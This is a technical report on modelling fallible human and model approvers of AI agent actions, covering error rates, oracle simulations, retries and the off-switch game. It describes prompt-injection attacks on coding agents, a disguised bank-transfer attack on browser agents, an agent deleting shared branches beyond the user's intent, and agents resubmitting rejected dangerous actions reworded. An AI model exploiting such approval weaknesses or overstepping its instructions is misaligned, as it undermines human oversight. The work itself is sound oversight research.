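# Modeling fallible approvers of AI agent actions

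## Approval gates and the two ways an approver can be wrong

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, so it can run commands on a computer, edit files, send email or spend money. Some of these actions are hard to undo, so many agent products include an approval gate, a rule that holds a proposed action until an approver accepts or rejects it. The approver is usually the user but can be a second language model. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 production agent systems as of April 2026 and found approval of this kind in 15.

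How much a gate protects depends on how often its approver is wrong and in which direction. Researchers who simulate gated agents have to choose an error rate, and they have often set it to zero by giving the simulated approver the correct answer. They could instead simulate an approver that errs at a fixed rate, tires, or defers to the agent, or they could use a weaker language model as the approver. All of these approver models use the same few quantities.

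### One command at the gate

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident in which a user asked Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to clean up old branches, which are parallel lines of work in a code repository. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. Such a deletion is hard to reverse, and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

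An approval gate can pause that command before it runs. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide for developers who build agents with the company's toolkit, describes the process. When the model proposes an action, the software around it checks an approval rule. The rule may cover every use of a tool or depend on the particulars. One example in the guide holds an email only if its subject line mentions a refund. If the rule applies, the run pauses and the approver gets the tool's name and arguments, here the delete command and its pattern. The approver accepts or rejects the action, and the same run continues from where it stopped. The pause can be long because a developer can store the run and resume it later, as OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* notes. An approver can also choose to accept all later calls to that tool for the rest of the run without being asked again.

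If the approver accepts, the branches are gone. If the approver rejects the deletion, the task continues. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, the agent sees the approver's reason and may change course. It might delete only the local copies, or ask which branches the user had in mind. It might also propose much the same deletion in different words, and the approver could then get it wrong a second time. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked) replaces the user as approver. After three rejections in a row or twenty in a session, the decisions go back to a person.

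### Counting the errors

Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 actions, the gate holds every one, and 10 of them are dangerous. The figures are invented.

| | Approver accepts | Approver rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Safe actions | 891 | 99 | 990 |
| Total | 894 | 106 | 1,000 |

The base rate *p* is the share of proposed actions that are dangerous, here 10 of 1,000, or 1%. The false-accept rate α is the share of dangerous actions that the approver accepts, here 3 of 10, or 30%. The catch rate is 1 − α, or 70%. The false-reject rate β is the share of safe actions that the approver rejects, here 99 of 990, or 10%.

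That leaves the escalation rate, the share of the agent's actions that go to the approver at all. In the table it is 100%. Real gates are more selective; auto mode, for instance, lets the agent read files and edit inside the project without review. Suppose a gate holds only 300 of the 1,000 actions, with 8 of the 10 dangerous ones among them. The escalation rate drops to 30%. An approver with the same α of 30% accepts 2.4 of those 8 on average, and the other 2 execute with nobody looking, so 4.4 dangerous actions in 10 get through. More generally, if the gate holds a share *h* of the dangerous actions, the share that executes is

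(1 − *h*) + *h*α

and only the second term is the approver's doing.

Retries make it more likely that a dangerous action is approved. If the agent makes *k* attempts at the same dangerous goal, and the approver's errors are independent across attempts, the probability that at least one is approved is 1 − (1 − α)^*k*. At α = 30%, three attempts give 66%. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) points out the same compounding in automated checks on whether an agent has finished its work. Independence is a strong assumption, since an approver who understood the danger the first time will probably recognise it again.

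Papers name these rates differently, and some of the names are misleading. Three studies with different designs show the range of names. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's proposals, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of them outside what the user had asked for ("overreach"). In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) ran a simulation that scored 125 coding actions for risk and sent the riskier ones to a modelled reviewer who tires.

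| Source | Name in the source | In the terms used here |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | unsafe approval rate | α |
| Hossain and colleagues | legitimate approval rate | 1 − β |
| Anthropic | false-negative rate | α |
| Anthropic | false-positive rate | β |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues | false-accept rate | α |
| Yan | overreach blocked | share of dangerous actions that do not execute |
| Yan | required-action completion | share of needed actions that execute |
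| Turan | missed-danger rate | 1 − *h*, the share of dangerous actions the gate never holds |
| Turan | false-alarm rate | share of safe actions the gate holds |
| Turan | danger-through | (1 − *h*) + *h*α |

Turan's first two rates describe the rule that decides what to escalate, before any approver has looked, and are the easiest to mistake for α and β. In Yan's study, some participants set standing rules in advance. Of the 148 overreach actions that executed in that group, a person approved 133 and a standing rule allowed the other 15 automatically. Those 15 should be counted as harm but left out of α.

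These rates also depend on which actions are labeled dangerous. Turan had a language model label the same 125 actions in three reviewer roles. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 of them safe and the "cautious" one 45, so the base rate of dangerous actions was 30% under the first set of labels and 64% under the second. The value of α may also differ between the two sets.

### Why one number misleads

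An approver who rejects every action has α = 0 but is useless, because β is then 100% and the agent can't take any action that needs approval. Hossain and colleagues therefore report the two rates together.

Less extreme approvers face the same trade-off. Anthropic's classifier has two stages, a quick filter instructed to lean toward blocking and a slower second check of whatever the filter flags. The filter alone had an α of 6.6% on 52 real cases of an agent overstepping its instructions, and a β of 8.5% on 10,000 ordinary actions. Adding the second stage lowered β to 0.4% but raised α to 17%, so judging whether it is worthwhile requires both rates.

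A different single number turns up more often than either: the approval rate, the share of all requests that the approver accepts. It is cheap to collect, because nobody has to know which requests were dangerous. For the same reason it says very little about α. The approval rate equals

*p*α + (1 − *p*)(1 − β)

so moving α all the way from 0 to 1 changes it by *p* and no more. If 1% of requests are dangerous, a perfect approver accepts 99% of them and an approver who clicks yes to everything accepts 100%. The approver in the table above, who misses 3 dangerous actions in 10, accepts 89.4%. That looks stricter than perfection, and the reason is 99 needless rejections.

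This matters for a common argument about rubber-stamping, or accepting requests with little or no examination. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and takes this as a sign that many of them click reflexively. If 1% of requests are dangerous, a 97% approval rate fits an approver who catches every dangerous request and rejects 2% of the safe ones, but it fits equally well an approver who catches none and rejects 3% of the safe ones. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. It adds that users reject 39% of the agent's plans, against 3% of permission requests, which suggests they are capable of saying no. But people reject plans for many reasons, such as wanting a different design, and few of those involve danger. Many users may well be clicking reflexively, but establishing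 that would take a test in which somebody knows which requests are dangerous. Anthropic also ran such a test, planting a dangerous command among ordinary prompts.

For the same reason, an approval rate from an experiment isn't comparable to one from daily use. A perfect approver would accept half the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study and 61% of those in Yan's. α and β are more comparable across settings if people behave the same way when dangerous requests are rare as when they make up half of what they see, which is far from certain.

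### The approver as a function

A simulation needs a rule for what the approver does with each request. The general form is a probability of acceptance:

Pr(accept) = *f*(*y*, *s*, *n*, *c*, *x*)

Here *y* is the action's true status, dangerous or safe; *s* is the stakes, or how much harm a mistake would do; *n* is the number of requests the approver has already seen; *c* is how confident the agent sounds; and *x* is the evidence on the approver's screen. α is the average of *f* over the dangerous actions that reach the approver, and 1 − β is its average over the safe ones.

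The rival models differ in which of these inputs affect the approver's decision. In the two simplest, only *y* does. An approver who is always right accepts safe actions with probability 1 and dangerous ones with probability 0, while a fixed-error approver accepts them with probabilities 1 − β and α. In a stakes-dependent model, those rates also vary with *s*. Models of fatigue add *n*, and models of deference add *c*. When a researcher uses a weaker language model as the approver, the researcher doesn't specify *f*, but has the model decide from *x* and measures its error rates.

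Real approvers have to infer danger too. A user looking at the branch deletion sees a command and must work out whether it is dangerous. A simulation can feed *y* directly into *f* only because its designer has already labelled every action, and this shortcut hides how much the evidence matters. In one of Hossain and colleagues' scenarios, an agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, although the user had said not to share them, and later asks to send that file to an approved auditor. The request itself doesn't reveal that the file contains those rows. With a conventional short prompt, participants accepted 55.0% of the dangerous proposals. With an interface that stated the user's restriction and traced where the file came from, a comparable group accepted 24.2%, but false rejections rose from 8.3% to 14.2%. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives another example, in which a prompt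 to run a setup script looks routine but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

Because α is an average, it also depends on which dangerous actions come up. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested their automated checks on 209 deliberately ruined pieces of work, and the checks accepted none. When they introduced a new family of defects without changing the checks, the false-accept rate was 23.3%.

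### The same agent with and without a gate

The same agent can run under different approvers. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes a manual mode in which the user approves actions, the auto mode in which the classifier does, and a bypass mode that skips nearly all approvals. A researcher can hold the base model fixed and measure what the gate adds. Zhu and Cai (2026) argue in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that any such result belongs to a configured system, which includes the model, the software around it, the environment, and the user or institution that delegates authority. The approver is part of that configuration, and in a simulation the researcher chooses it.

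If the agent proposes the same actions either way, it executes all of the dangerous ones when running autonomously and (1 − *h*) + *h*α of them behind the gate, so the gate removes *h*(1 − α). In a simulation with a perfect approver, the gate removes *h*. This overstates the safety gain by 43% if the true α is 30%, and makes it look five times as large as it is if α is 80%. The simulation also overstates performance, because a perfect approver never blocks safe work and its rejections, unlike a fallible approver's, are reliable evidence that the agent's last step was wrong.

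Measurements on real products have the same structure. Trajectory Labs, a testing firm, attacked several coding agents for Anthropic with malicious instructions hidden in material the agents read. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the company's Codex agent, 19.03% of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83% with Codex's automatic reviewer switched on (OpenAI has since released a new version of that reviewer). The gated setup therefore lowered the success rate by about 13 percentage points. A simulated approver who is always right would have lowered it by all 19, if every attack had to pass it. Against Anthropic's latest models, attacks succeeded on average 0.09% of the time with no gate, so the choice of approver could hardly have affected the results.

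In Turan's simulation, when the gate escalates all 125 actions, 69% of the dangerous ones get through if the reviewer stays fully reliable for only 10 reviews, 57% if for 25, and 39% if for 50. The actions and the gate are identical in all three runs, and a perfect reviewer would let no dangerous actions through, so these failures are all due to the reviewer.

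## Simulated approvers who are always right

An oracle approver is a simulated approver who is always right. No person is always right, and Turan lists the "perfect, infinitely-available oracle" among the false assumptions behind tests of approval gates. There are still good reasons to use an oracle in an experiment.

### What an oracle is good for

When an agent fails a task that it could have finished by asking a person one question, it may never have asked, or it may have received a bad answer. These causes are hard to tell apart when real people give the answers. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) nearly eliminate bad answers as a cause. They took 300 programming and database tasks, deleted or muddled three to five necessary details in each, and gave the agent a tool for asking about them. A language model behind the tool compares the agent's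 question with a list of the missing details. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns the stored answer. Otherwise it returns the fixed phrase "irrelevant question".

On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% when it had all the details from the start and 39.3% when it had to ask for them. On the programming tasks, its solve rate fell from 69.1% to 9.4%. Since a well-targeted question gets the right answer unless the matching model makes a mistake, nearly all of that drop comes from how the agent asks. The matching model is frozen and openly available, so another laboratory can repeat the experiment years later with the same simulated human, which would be impossible with a panel of volunteers.

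Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, use an even simpler oracle, which accepts every request. Their agent tracks where its data came from and asks for approval only when an action would break a rule about untrusted or confidential data. They ran it on harmless tasks and counted the approval requests in successful runs, where it is reasonable to assume that a person would accept every one. They left out failed runs because in most of those the agent kept attempting actions that broke the rules and made no progress, which a person would soon have noticed. Their agent needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than an earlier system with the same kind of tracking. This result measures how often the agent has to ask, so the approver's skill hardly affects it.

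Assuming that the approver is always right would matter if the paper were measuring how many tasks get finished. In one of its examples, an email contains ten to-do items, and each needs its own approval. An approver with a false-reject rate of 10% would let all ten through only 35% of the time, if the errors are independent. The agent can instead ask the user once to endorse the whole email as trustworthy, which raises the figure to 90%, but one mistaken endorsement of a malicious email then releases all ten actions. Neither problem appears in a simulation where the approver is always right.

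An oracle also gives an upper bound on safety. With α = 0, the gate stops every dangerous action it holds, so no approver can do better on the same requests. If an agent is still too dangerous with an oracle approving its actions, better training or a clearer prompt for the human won't fix it, so the designer has to change which actions the gate holds.

The bound is less helpful for choosing between two gates. With an oracle, a gate that holds 95% of the dangerous actions beats one that holds 85%. But suppose the first asks so often that its approver's α rises to 40%, while the second's stays at 20%. The gates then remove 57% and 68% of the dangerous actions, and the order reverses. (These figures are invented.)

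It also matters who decided what "right" means. *Ajar* (2026), a test of defenses for agents, uses an oracle that labels an action "allow" if it moves the world toward the task's goal or reads data the task needs, and "deny" otherwise. The rule is fixed, but the underlying benchmark's checks confirm only some of the labels, and none for actions that only read data, because reading changes nothing the checks inspect. *Ajar* derives the labels for reads from the list of tools each task requires, and acknowledges that this part of the measurement rests on judgment.

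### The simulated users in Magentic-UI

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype in which a person and a team of agents share the work. The person can edit the plan before the agents start, the agents can ask for help when they get stuck, and an approval gate holds actions that look irreversible. To estimate what the person contributes, the researchers replaced the person with a language model that had no tools. They ran 162 validation tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that can require web browsing, reading files and writing code. The simulated user commented on the plan, helped when asked, and supplied the final answer if the agents produced none.

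The agents ran on GPT-4o in every condition. One simulated user ran on o4-mini, a model that outperforms GPT-4o on many tasks. The other also ran on GPT-4o but had the human-written solution plan that comes with each GAIA task and often contains the answer.

| Condition | Tasks solved | Tasks with a request for help | Requests in each such task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents alone | 30.3% | none | none |
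| Smarter user | 42.6% | 4.3% | 1.7 |
| User with side information | 51.9% | 10% | 1.1 |
| People (listed with GAIA test-set results) | 92% | not applicable | not applicable |

The smarter user has no answer key and can be wrong about anything, so it is far from an oracle. Its contribution looks much like what a better model would add anywhere in the system. Magentic-UI running on o4-mini with no user scored 42.5% on GAIA's test questions, though the comparison is loose because the smarter user was tested on a different set of questions.

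The user with side information is much closer to an oracle, since it often has the answer before the agents begin. It still falls short because it is instructed to guide the agents indirectly and because it is GPT-4o, which can misread the information it has. Even with this user's help, success stayed 40 points below the human score.

Mozannar and colleagues call these results a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because a real user can step in at any time and the simulated one mostly waits for the system to ask. That seems right for a person who knows as much as the simulated user. But most people who give an agent a question don't have a written solution, so 51.9% may well be too high for them.

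The user with side information supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks. It also accidentally revealed the answer in 6% of the tasks where the agents supplied one themselves. Together, these cases make up about 23% of all tasks, and the improvement over the agents alone was 21.6 percentage points. The improvement may have come entirely from the user giving the agents answers, though the published figures don't establish that it did.

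 The comments on the plan probably helped too.

This experiment did not test the approval of dangerous actions. Mozannar and colleagues ran a separate set of 24 adversarial scenarios, and no attack succeeded against the default configuration. In 18 of them, the agent stopped to ask the user, often about a revised plan. The sandbox around the agents limited the damage if the user agreed to something risky. The scenarios did not measure how often a hurried user would have agreed.

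### Confirmers that follow a rule

In *The Verifiable Action Card*, Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026) simulate the approval of dangerous actions proposed by agents that operate a web browser. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to "save this transfer as a draft". The page's only button is labelled "Save draft", but clicking it sends 5,000 to an attacker through hidden form fields. An ordinary confirmation prompt takes its wording from the button. The card takes the recipient, amount and destination from the form itself and shows them outside the web page, where the page can't alter them.

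No people took part. For the ordinary prompt, the simulated approver rejects an action if the visible summary contains "delete", "transfer", "wire", "withdraw" or "pay" and the user's instruction doesn't contain the same word. It accepts everything else. For the card, the simulated approver sees the true description and rejects any action the software marked as elevated risk. The software applies that mark when the form contains an outside recipient or an amount that the user never mentioned, or when the user's task didn't call for such an action.

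Across 293 trials, attacks succeeded 78% of the time with no gate, 72% with the ordinary prompt and 0% with the card. The card blocked no legitimate tasks.

Irshad and colleagues' algorithm gives the human a different rule in each condition, although they attribute the whole gap between 72% and 0% to the evidence on the screen, on the grounds that the human is identical in both. Suppose the confirmer with the list of five verbs looks at the card for the disguised transfer. The card accurately shows the word "transfer", the attacker's address and the amount. "Transfer" also appears in the user's instruction, so the rule accepts without checking the recipient, and the money goes to the attacker.

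The 0% therefore depends heavily on the risk mark. The card's confirmer copies the mark, so software that blocked every elevated-risk action without asking anyone would have scored the same. The scenarios also favor the mark, because the attacks involve unmentioned recipients, inflated amounts and unrequested actions, while the legitimate pages either have no outside recipient or use details that the user supplied. In one attack, the page shows the correct payee until the confirmer accepts, then swaps in the attacker's account. The software, not the confirmer, stops that payment by comparing the outgoing request with the approved one.

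The result is still useful because it shows that the card makes detection possible. Even the most careful approver could not detect the transfer from the words "Save draft". The 0% assumes that the approver then heeds every warning. Irshad and colleagues accept much of this. They claim a property of the interface, not a rate at which real people would catch attacks, and they call for a study with human participants. Agents in the card condition reached the malicious action in 76% of attack trials. If people accepted it at the 24.2% rate from Hossain and colleagues' most informative interface, up to 18% of the attacks would succeed.

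### When the approver knows the solution

The card's confirmer overstates safety because it never ignores a warning. Magentic-UI's user with side information may overstate task performance because it has information that a real user wouldn't. Either distortion can occur without the other. An approver might have the solution and still approve dangerous actions, or it might judge danger perfectly without having any information about the solution.

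A rejection can give an agent information even if it comes without an explanation. Suppose an agent sees four equally plausible ways to do a step, and only one is correct. Alone, it succeeds 25% of the time. If an oracle rejects every wrong choice, the agent's success rate rises to 50% with one retry and 100% with three, even though the agent itself is no better at the task.

How much information leaks depends on what the approver judges. An approver that rejects only dangerous actions still lets the agent make harmless mistakes. A live approver that used labels like those in *Ajar* would leak far more, because it would deny anything the task doesn't need. (*Ajar* uses its labels to score defenses, so the problem doesn't arise there.) Kolluri and colleagues assume an approver that always says yes, which leaks nothing because its answer is always the same.

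Corrections in words give away more of the solution than verdicts alone. In *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026), a human reviewer checks reference solutions that an agent builds for phone tasks. The reviewer gives one of two verdicts plus general advice, and never reveals the expected answers. Yet one example of that advice says that a message has to go through the app's programming interface, not its database, which is a large part of the solution to that step. This does no harm here because the aim is to produce a good reference solution, but the same advice in a scored run would inflate the result.

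The obvious control is to limit the approver to a bare yes or no and to cap the number of retries. A researcher can also penalize each query. Trinh and colleagues do this by scoring both the share of missing details the agent recovers and the share of its questions that are relevant. An agent that needs 50 questions to recover four of five details scores 14.5%. A bare yes or no is less realistic, because real approvers often explain a rejection and a good agent should be able to use the explanation.

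Keeping the solution away from the approver is safer still. The simulated user in *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, has no access to the preferences that the agent is supposed to infer, and any extra information it can give is scripted. Mozannar and colleagues relied on careful prompting instead, and some answers still leaked.

Success rates are a poor way to detect such leaks. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) tested the same GPT-5.5 agent on 375 customer-service and similar tasks and changed only the simulated user. Across seven simulated users, the agent's mean score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%. The users' most common fault was volunteering information before the agent asked for it, against explicit instructions. This lowered the agent's pass rate by only about 4 points on average, but the agent made 1.06 fewer tool calls in successful runs. This is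 probably because the user would have given information such as a phone number on request, so volunteering it saved the agent a step without giving away the solution. In GAIA, the leaked item can be the answer itself. In both cases, researchers have to read the transcripts to detect leaks. When Jain and Sandhu had a language model grade their transcripts, 24.4% of the successful runs contained some breach of the simulated user's instructions.

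A stricter control is to end the run at the first rejection. The agent then cannot use information from the rejection or improve its task success by retrying. This also penalizes agents that would have recovered honestly, for example by asking what the user meant. Comparing these runs with runs in which the agent may continue shows how much of its score depends on what happens after a rejection. The transcripts of the continued runs can then show whether the agent recovered by its own reasoning or by elimination.

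## Approvers with fixed or stakes-dependent error rates

An oracle approver has the true label of every action, so the easiest way to make it fallible is to corrupt the label. The simulation flips "dangerous" to "safe" with probability α and "safe" to "dangerous" with probability β, and the approver then applies the oracle's decision rule to the resulting label.

### Flipping the label

This approver's main advantage is having only two parameters. Nobody knows the right α for a particular user and agent, and measured values vary widely, but a researcher can run the same tasks over a grid of values and see where the conclusion changes. The uncertainty doesn't matter much if a gate helps at every plausible α. If it helps only when α is below 20%, the researcher at least knows to check whether α is that low. The grid also includes the oracle, at α = β = 0, and the agent without a gate, at α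 = 1 and β = 0.

The whole procedure fits in a few lines:

```
draw(seed, task, step, attempt):
    r = random generator seeded with hash(seed, task, step, attempt)
    return r.uniform(0, 1)

review(dangerous, u, alpha, beta):       # True means accept
    if dangerous: return u < alpha
    else:         return u >= beta

for (alpha, beta) in grid:
    for seed in seeds:                   # same seeds for every cell
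        for task in tasks:
            reset agent and environment with seed
            for step in 1..n:
                action = agent.propose()
                accepted = True
                if gate_holds(action):
                    u = draw(seed, task, step, attempt=1)
                    accepted = review(is_dangerous(action), u, alpha, beta)
                if accepted: execute(action)
                else:        tell the agent "rejected"
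            record harm done and whether the task finished
```

The `draw` function returns the same number whenever it gets the same seed, task, step and attempt, so every cell of the grid uses the same random numbers. If the approver wrongly allows a dangerous action at α = 0.1, it also allows that action at α = 0.5, because the action's number is below both.

Using the same random numbers in each condition makes comparisons much more precise. Suppose a researcher compares α = 0.4 with α = 0.5 on 100 runs of 50 steps, where 2% of proposals are dangerous. The true difference in the share of runs with some harm is about 6 percentage points. With fresh random numbers in each condition, the standard error of the measured difference is about 7 points, so the measured difference could easily have the wrong sign. Sharing the numbers reduces the standard error to about 2.5 points, and the measured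 difference can't have the wrong sign.

The conditions become less closely paired once a rejection changes the agent's later actions, because step 12 may be a different action in each. A researcher can reduce this problem by keying the random draw to the action's text instead of the step number.

The grid also includes the line α + β = 1, where the approver does not distinguish good actions from bad ones. An approver who rejects a random share *v* of all actions is on this line, with β = *v* and α = 1 − *v*, but still prevents some harm because some of the rejected actions are harmful. *Claim Laundering* (2026) controls for this in experiments with a gate on an agent's purchases in WebShop, a simulated online shop. The control vetoes purchases at random, at the same rate as the real gate. Only the gate's improvement over this control is evidence that it can distinguish good purchases from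 bad ones.

### Inspection errors in factories

Quality engineers have used this model for at least fifty years. In acceptance sampling, an inspector examines a sample from a batch of goods and accepts the batch if the sample has no more than a set number of defective items. Maisano, Ferrara and Franceschini (2025) note in *Characteristic Curves for Multiple-Inspector Sampling Plans with Inspection Errors* that the standard sampling plans assume the inspector finds every defect and never marks a good item as defective.

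The usual correction gives each inspector two fixed error rates. In the notation used here, the share of items that the inspector calls defective is

*p*′ = (1 − α)*p* + β(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the true share. (Sampling textbooks often use α for the supplier's risk that a good batch fails and β for the customer's risk that a bad one passes, which is roughly the reverse.)

When defects are rare, the reported defect rate *p*′ can be far from the true rate *p*. *Effect of Inspection Errors on the Performance of Inspection Plans* (Khan and Duffuaa, 2002) uses error rates from a 1973 paper by Collins, Case and Bennett. The worst pair is 1% false rejects and 15% false accepts. If 1% of items are defective, an inspector with those error rates reports 1.84% as defective, and more than half of the reported defects are good items. An operator who estimated an agent's base rate of dangerous actions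 by counting rejections would make the same mistake. If α and β are known, the operator can correct the estimate with *p* = (*p*′ − β)/(1 − α − β). For an approver who vetoes at random, the denominator is zero and *p* can't be estimated from the rejections.

Khan and Duffuaa also calculated how inspectors' errors affect the goods that leave the factory. In one of their plans, the inspector samples 150 items from a batch of 4,000 and accepts the batch if at most 5 look defective. False accepts raised the share of defective goods going out, whatever the quality coming in. False rejects lowered it by causing more items to be inspected, which increased the workload. So a factory can look safer because its inspectors wrongly reject good items. The same thing happens with agents when a rejection ends the task.

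The factory literature also provides checks for a simulator. *Statistically and economically based attribute acceptance sampling models with inspection errors*, a dissertation, derives the distribution of the number of defects an inspector reports, given the number really in the sample. Maisano and colleagues write this reported number as the sum of two binomial counts, one for real defects caught and one for good items wrongly rejected. For a batch of 50 actions with one dangerous action, α = 0.5 and β = 0.03, the approver should reject 0.5 + 1.47 = 1.97 actions on average, so a simulator whose average settles on a different number has a bug.

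### Harm over a long task

The probability that a single step does harm is *p*α: the agent has to propose something dangerous and the approver has to accept it. The step is harmless with probability 1 − *p*α. If the steps are independent, *n* of them are all harmless with probability (1 − *p*α)^*n*, so the probability that at least one dangerous action runs is

1 − (1 − *p*α)^*n*

This assumes the gate holds every action. If it holds only a share *h* of the dangerous ones, (1 − *h*) + *h*α replaces α.

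In a task of 50 steps where 2% of proposals are dangerous, the chance of at least one dangerous action is about 64% without an approver. An approver who misses half of the dangerous proposals lowers it to 40%, and one who misses a tenth (α = 0.1) lowers it to 10%. These gains shrink as tasks get longer. At α = 0.1, the chance over 500 steps is 63%, about the same as over 50 steps without an approver. Cutting α by a factor of ten allows about ten times as many steps at the same risk.

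Independence between steps matters a great deal. An agent that has picked up a malicious instruction from a web page will probably propose several dangerous actions in a row, while most other runs contain none. If one run in ten is compromised this way and proposes ten dangerous actions among its 50, the base rate of dangerous actions is still 2%.

| Approver | Danger spread evenly over runs | Danger concentrated in one run in ten |
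|---|---|---|
| No gate | 64% | 10% |
| α = 0.5 | 40% | 10% |
| α = 0.1 | 10% | 6.5% |

When dangerous actions are concentrated, so that a single run contains ten of them, an approver who catches each with probability one half has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of catching them all and preventing harm. The approver still halves the number of dangerous actions executed, on average, so a simulation should record both the share of runs that avoid harm and the number of dangerous actions executed. If possible, the simulation should also take the pattern of dangerous proposals from a real agent instead of scattering them at random.

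### False rejects and retries

A false reject wastes at least some time, and in the harshest case any rejection ends the task. In that case, an approver that wrongly rejects 3% of safe actions (β = 0.03) would let a task with 50 safe actions finish only about 22% of the time (0.97^50). For 90% of such tasks to finish, β would have to be about 0.2%. Requiring approval less often also helps. If only 10 of the 50 actions need approval, 74% of the tasks finish.

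Ending the task at the first rejection also makes the gate look safer. With *p* = 0.02, α = 0.1 and β = 0.03, the chance that a dangerous action runs within 50 steps is 9.5% if the agent continues after rejections, but 3.7% if the first rejection ends the run. The chance falls because most runs stop before they reach a dangerous action, even though the approver is no better at spotting one. This is the same effect as in the factory result, and it is a good reason to report the completion rate next to every harm rate.

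Real agents can usually retry, so suppose the agent may resubmit each rejected action once. If the approver's second verdict is independent of the first and has the same error rates, a safe action is blocked only when the approver is wrong twice. This happens with probability β² = 0.0009, so 96% of 50-step tasks finish without a safe action being blocked. Resubmission also raises the acceptance rate for dangerous actions from 10% to 19%.

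But an approver's second verdict on the same prompt is correlated with the first. An approver who accepted a setup script because the danger was buried in a file will not see the danger by looking at the same prompt again. Similarly, a user who rejected a harmless command because they didn't recognise it probably still won't recognise it a minute later. A model can represent this with one extra parameter, the probability that the approver repeats the first verdict instead of deciding afresh.

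| Retry rule | 50 safe actions all accepted | At least one dangerous action runs |
|---|---|---|
| No retry | 22% | 10% |
| One retry, verdict always repeated | 22% | 10% |
| One retry, verdict repeated half the time | 46% | 14% |
| One retry, fresh verdict | 96% | 17% |

The right-hand column again assumes that the agent carries on after a final rejection. In the pseudocode, keying the draw to the action's text without the attempt number gives the row where the verdict always repeats, and adding the attempt number gives the row with fresh verdicts. A researcher who adds retries without considering whether verdicts should repeat will usually get fresh ones, and therefore a gate that hardly interferes with work.

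The automated checks that Bhardwaj and colleagues tested are deterministic, so they always give the same verdict on unchanged work, and rejected work can pass only if the agent changes it. An approver's error rate on the revised work may differ from its rate on the first attempt. *Claim Laundering* has a simulated phone on which the action that completes the task silently does nothing 40% of the time on the first attempt and 20% of the time on later ones. A researcher could likewise give an approver separate error rates for first and later attempts.

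Whatever the dependence between the reviews, allowing a retry can only raise the acceptance rates for dangerous and safe actions, because an action runs if either review accepts it. Requiring both reviews to accept can only lower these rates. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that adding a second check which must also pass can never raise α or lower β, however bad the second check is.

How far α falls depends on whether the reviewers' errors coincide. Multiplying two error rates of 10% gives 1%, but two reviewers who both overlook hidden file contents will miss the same actions. Maisano and colleagues multiply the rates but acknowledge that this would fail for inspectors who share a blind spot. They also identify the cruder mistake of multiplying overall approval rates. When 2% of actions are dangerous, two perfect approvers both accept an action 98% of the time, not 96%, because both accept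 exactly the safe actions. Fixing each action's label as safe or dangerous before drawing any verdicts avoids this error.

### The noisily rational approver

A user who carelessly lets an agent delete a scratch file may still stop it from wiping a production database. An approver with a fixed error rate α would miss both equally often. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a human whose errors depend on the stakes. The paper studies whether a robot would let a person switch it off, but its game has the structure of an approval gate.

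The robot is considering an action whose value to the human is *U*. The human knows *U*, but the robot has only a belief about it. The robot wants what is best for the human. It can act at once, which yields *U*, switch itself off, which yields 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot therefore decides for itself whether to ask, a decision that most approval gates leave to a rule.

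If the human is perfectly rational, allowing the action whenever *U* is at least 0 and stopping it otherwise, waiting is never worse than the robot's other two options. It is strictly better if the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative, because the human will stop the action when *U* is negative. If the human vetoes at random, so that the choice has nothing to do with *U*, waiting is never better than the best of the other two options.

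Between these extremes is the "noisily rational" human, who accepts with probability

Pr(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*U*/τ))

This is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 for very harmful actions to 1 for very useful ones. The parameter τ sets how noisy the human is. (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call it β, which this report already uses for the false-reject rate.) As τ approaches 0 the human stops making errors, and as τ grows the human's choice approaches a coin toss. For any τ in between, most errors occur near *U* = 0, where they make little difference.

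When should the robot defer to such a human? Suppose its belief about *U* is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(*C*)

Here π′ is the slope of the acceptance curve, and *C* is the event that the human overrides what the robot would have done on its own. The first term is what the robot gains because the human is more likely to accept when *U* is higher. The second is what it would expect to lose if overrides were random. Waiting is the best option exactly when the first term is larger. The robot should therefore wait when it is unsure and the human is fairly reliable, but not when it is confident and the human is erratic. The paper's example of the second case is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler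 an off switch.

Two hypothetical actions illustrate the effect of stakes. In both cases, τ = 2 and the agent is 90% sure that the user wants the action. Deleting a scratch file is worth 1 if the user wants it gone and −1 if not. Deleting a set of branches on a shared server is worth 10 if the user wants them gone and −10 if not.

| | Scratch file (±1) | Shared branches (±10) |
|---|---|---|
| Approver accepts an unwanted deletion | 38% | 0.7% |
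| Approver rejects a wanted deletion | 38% | 0.7% |
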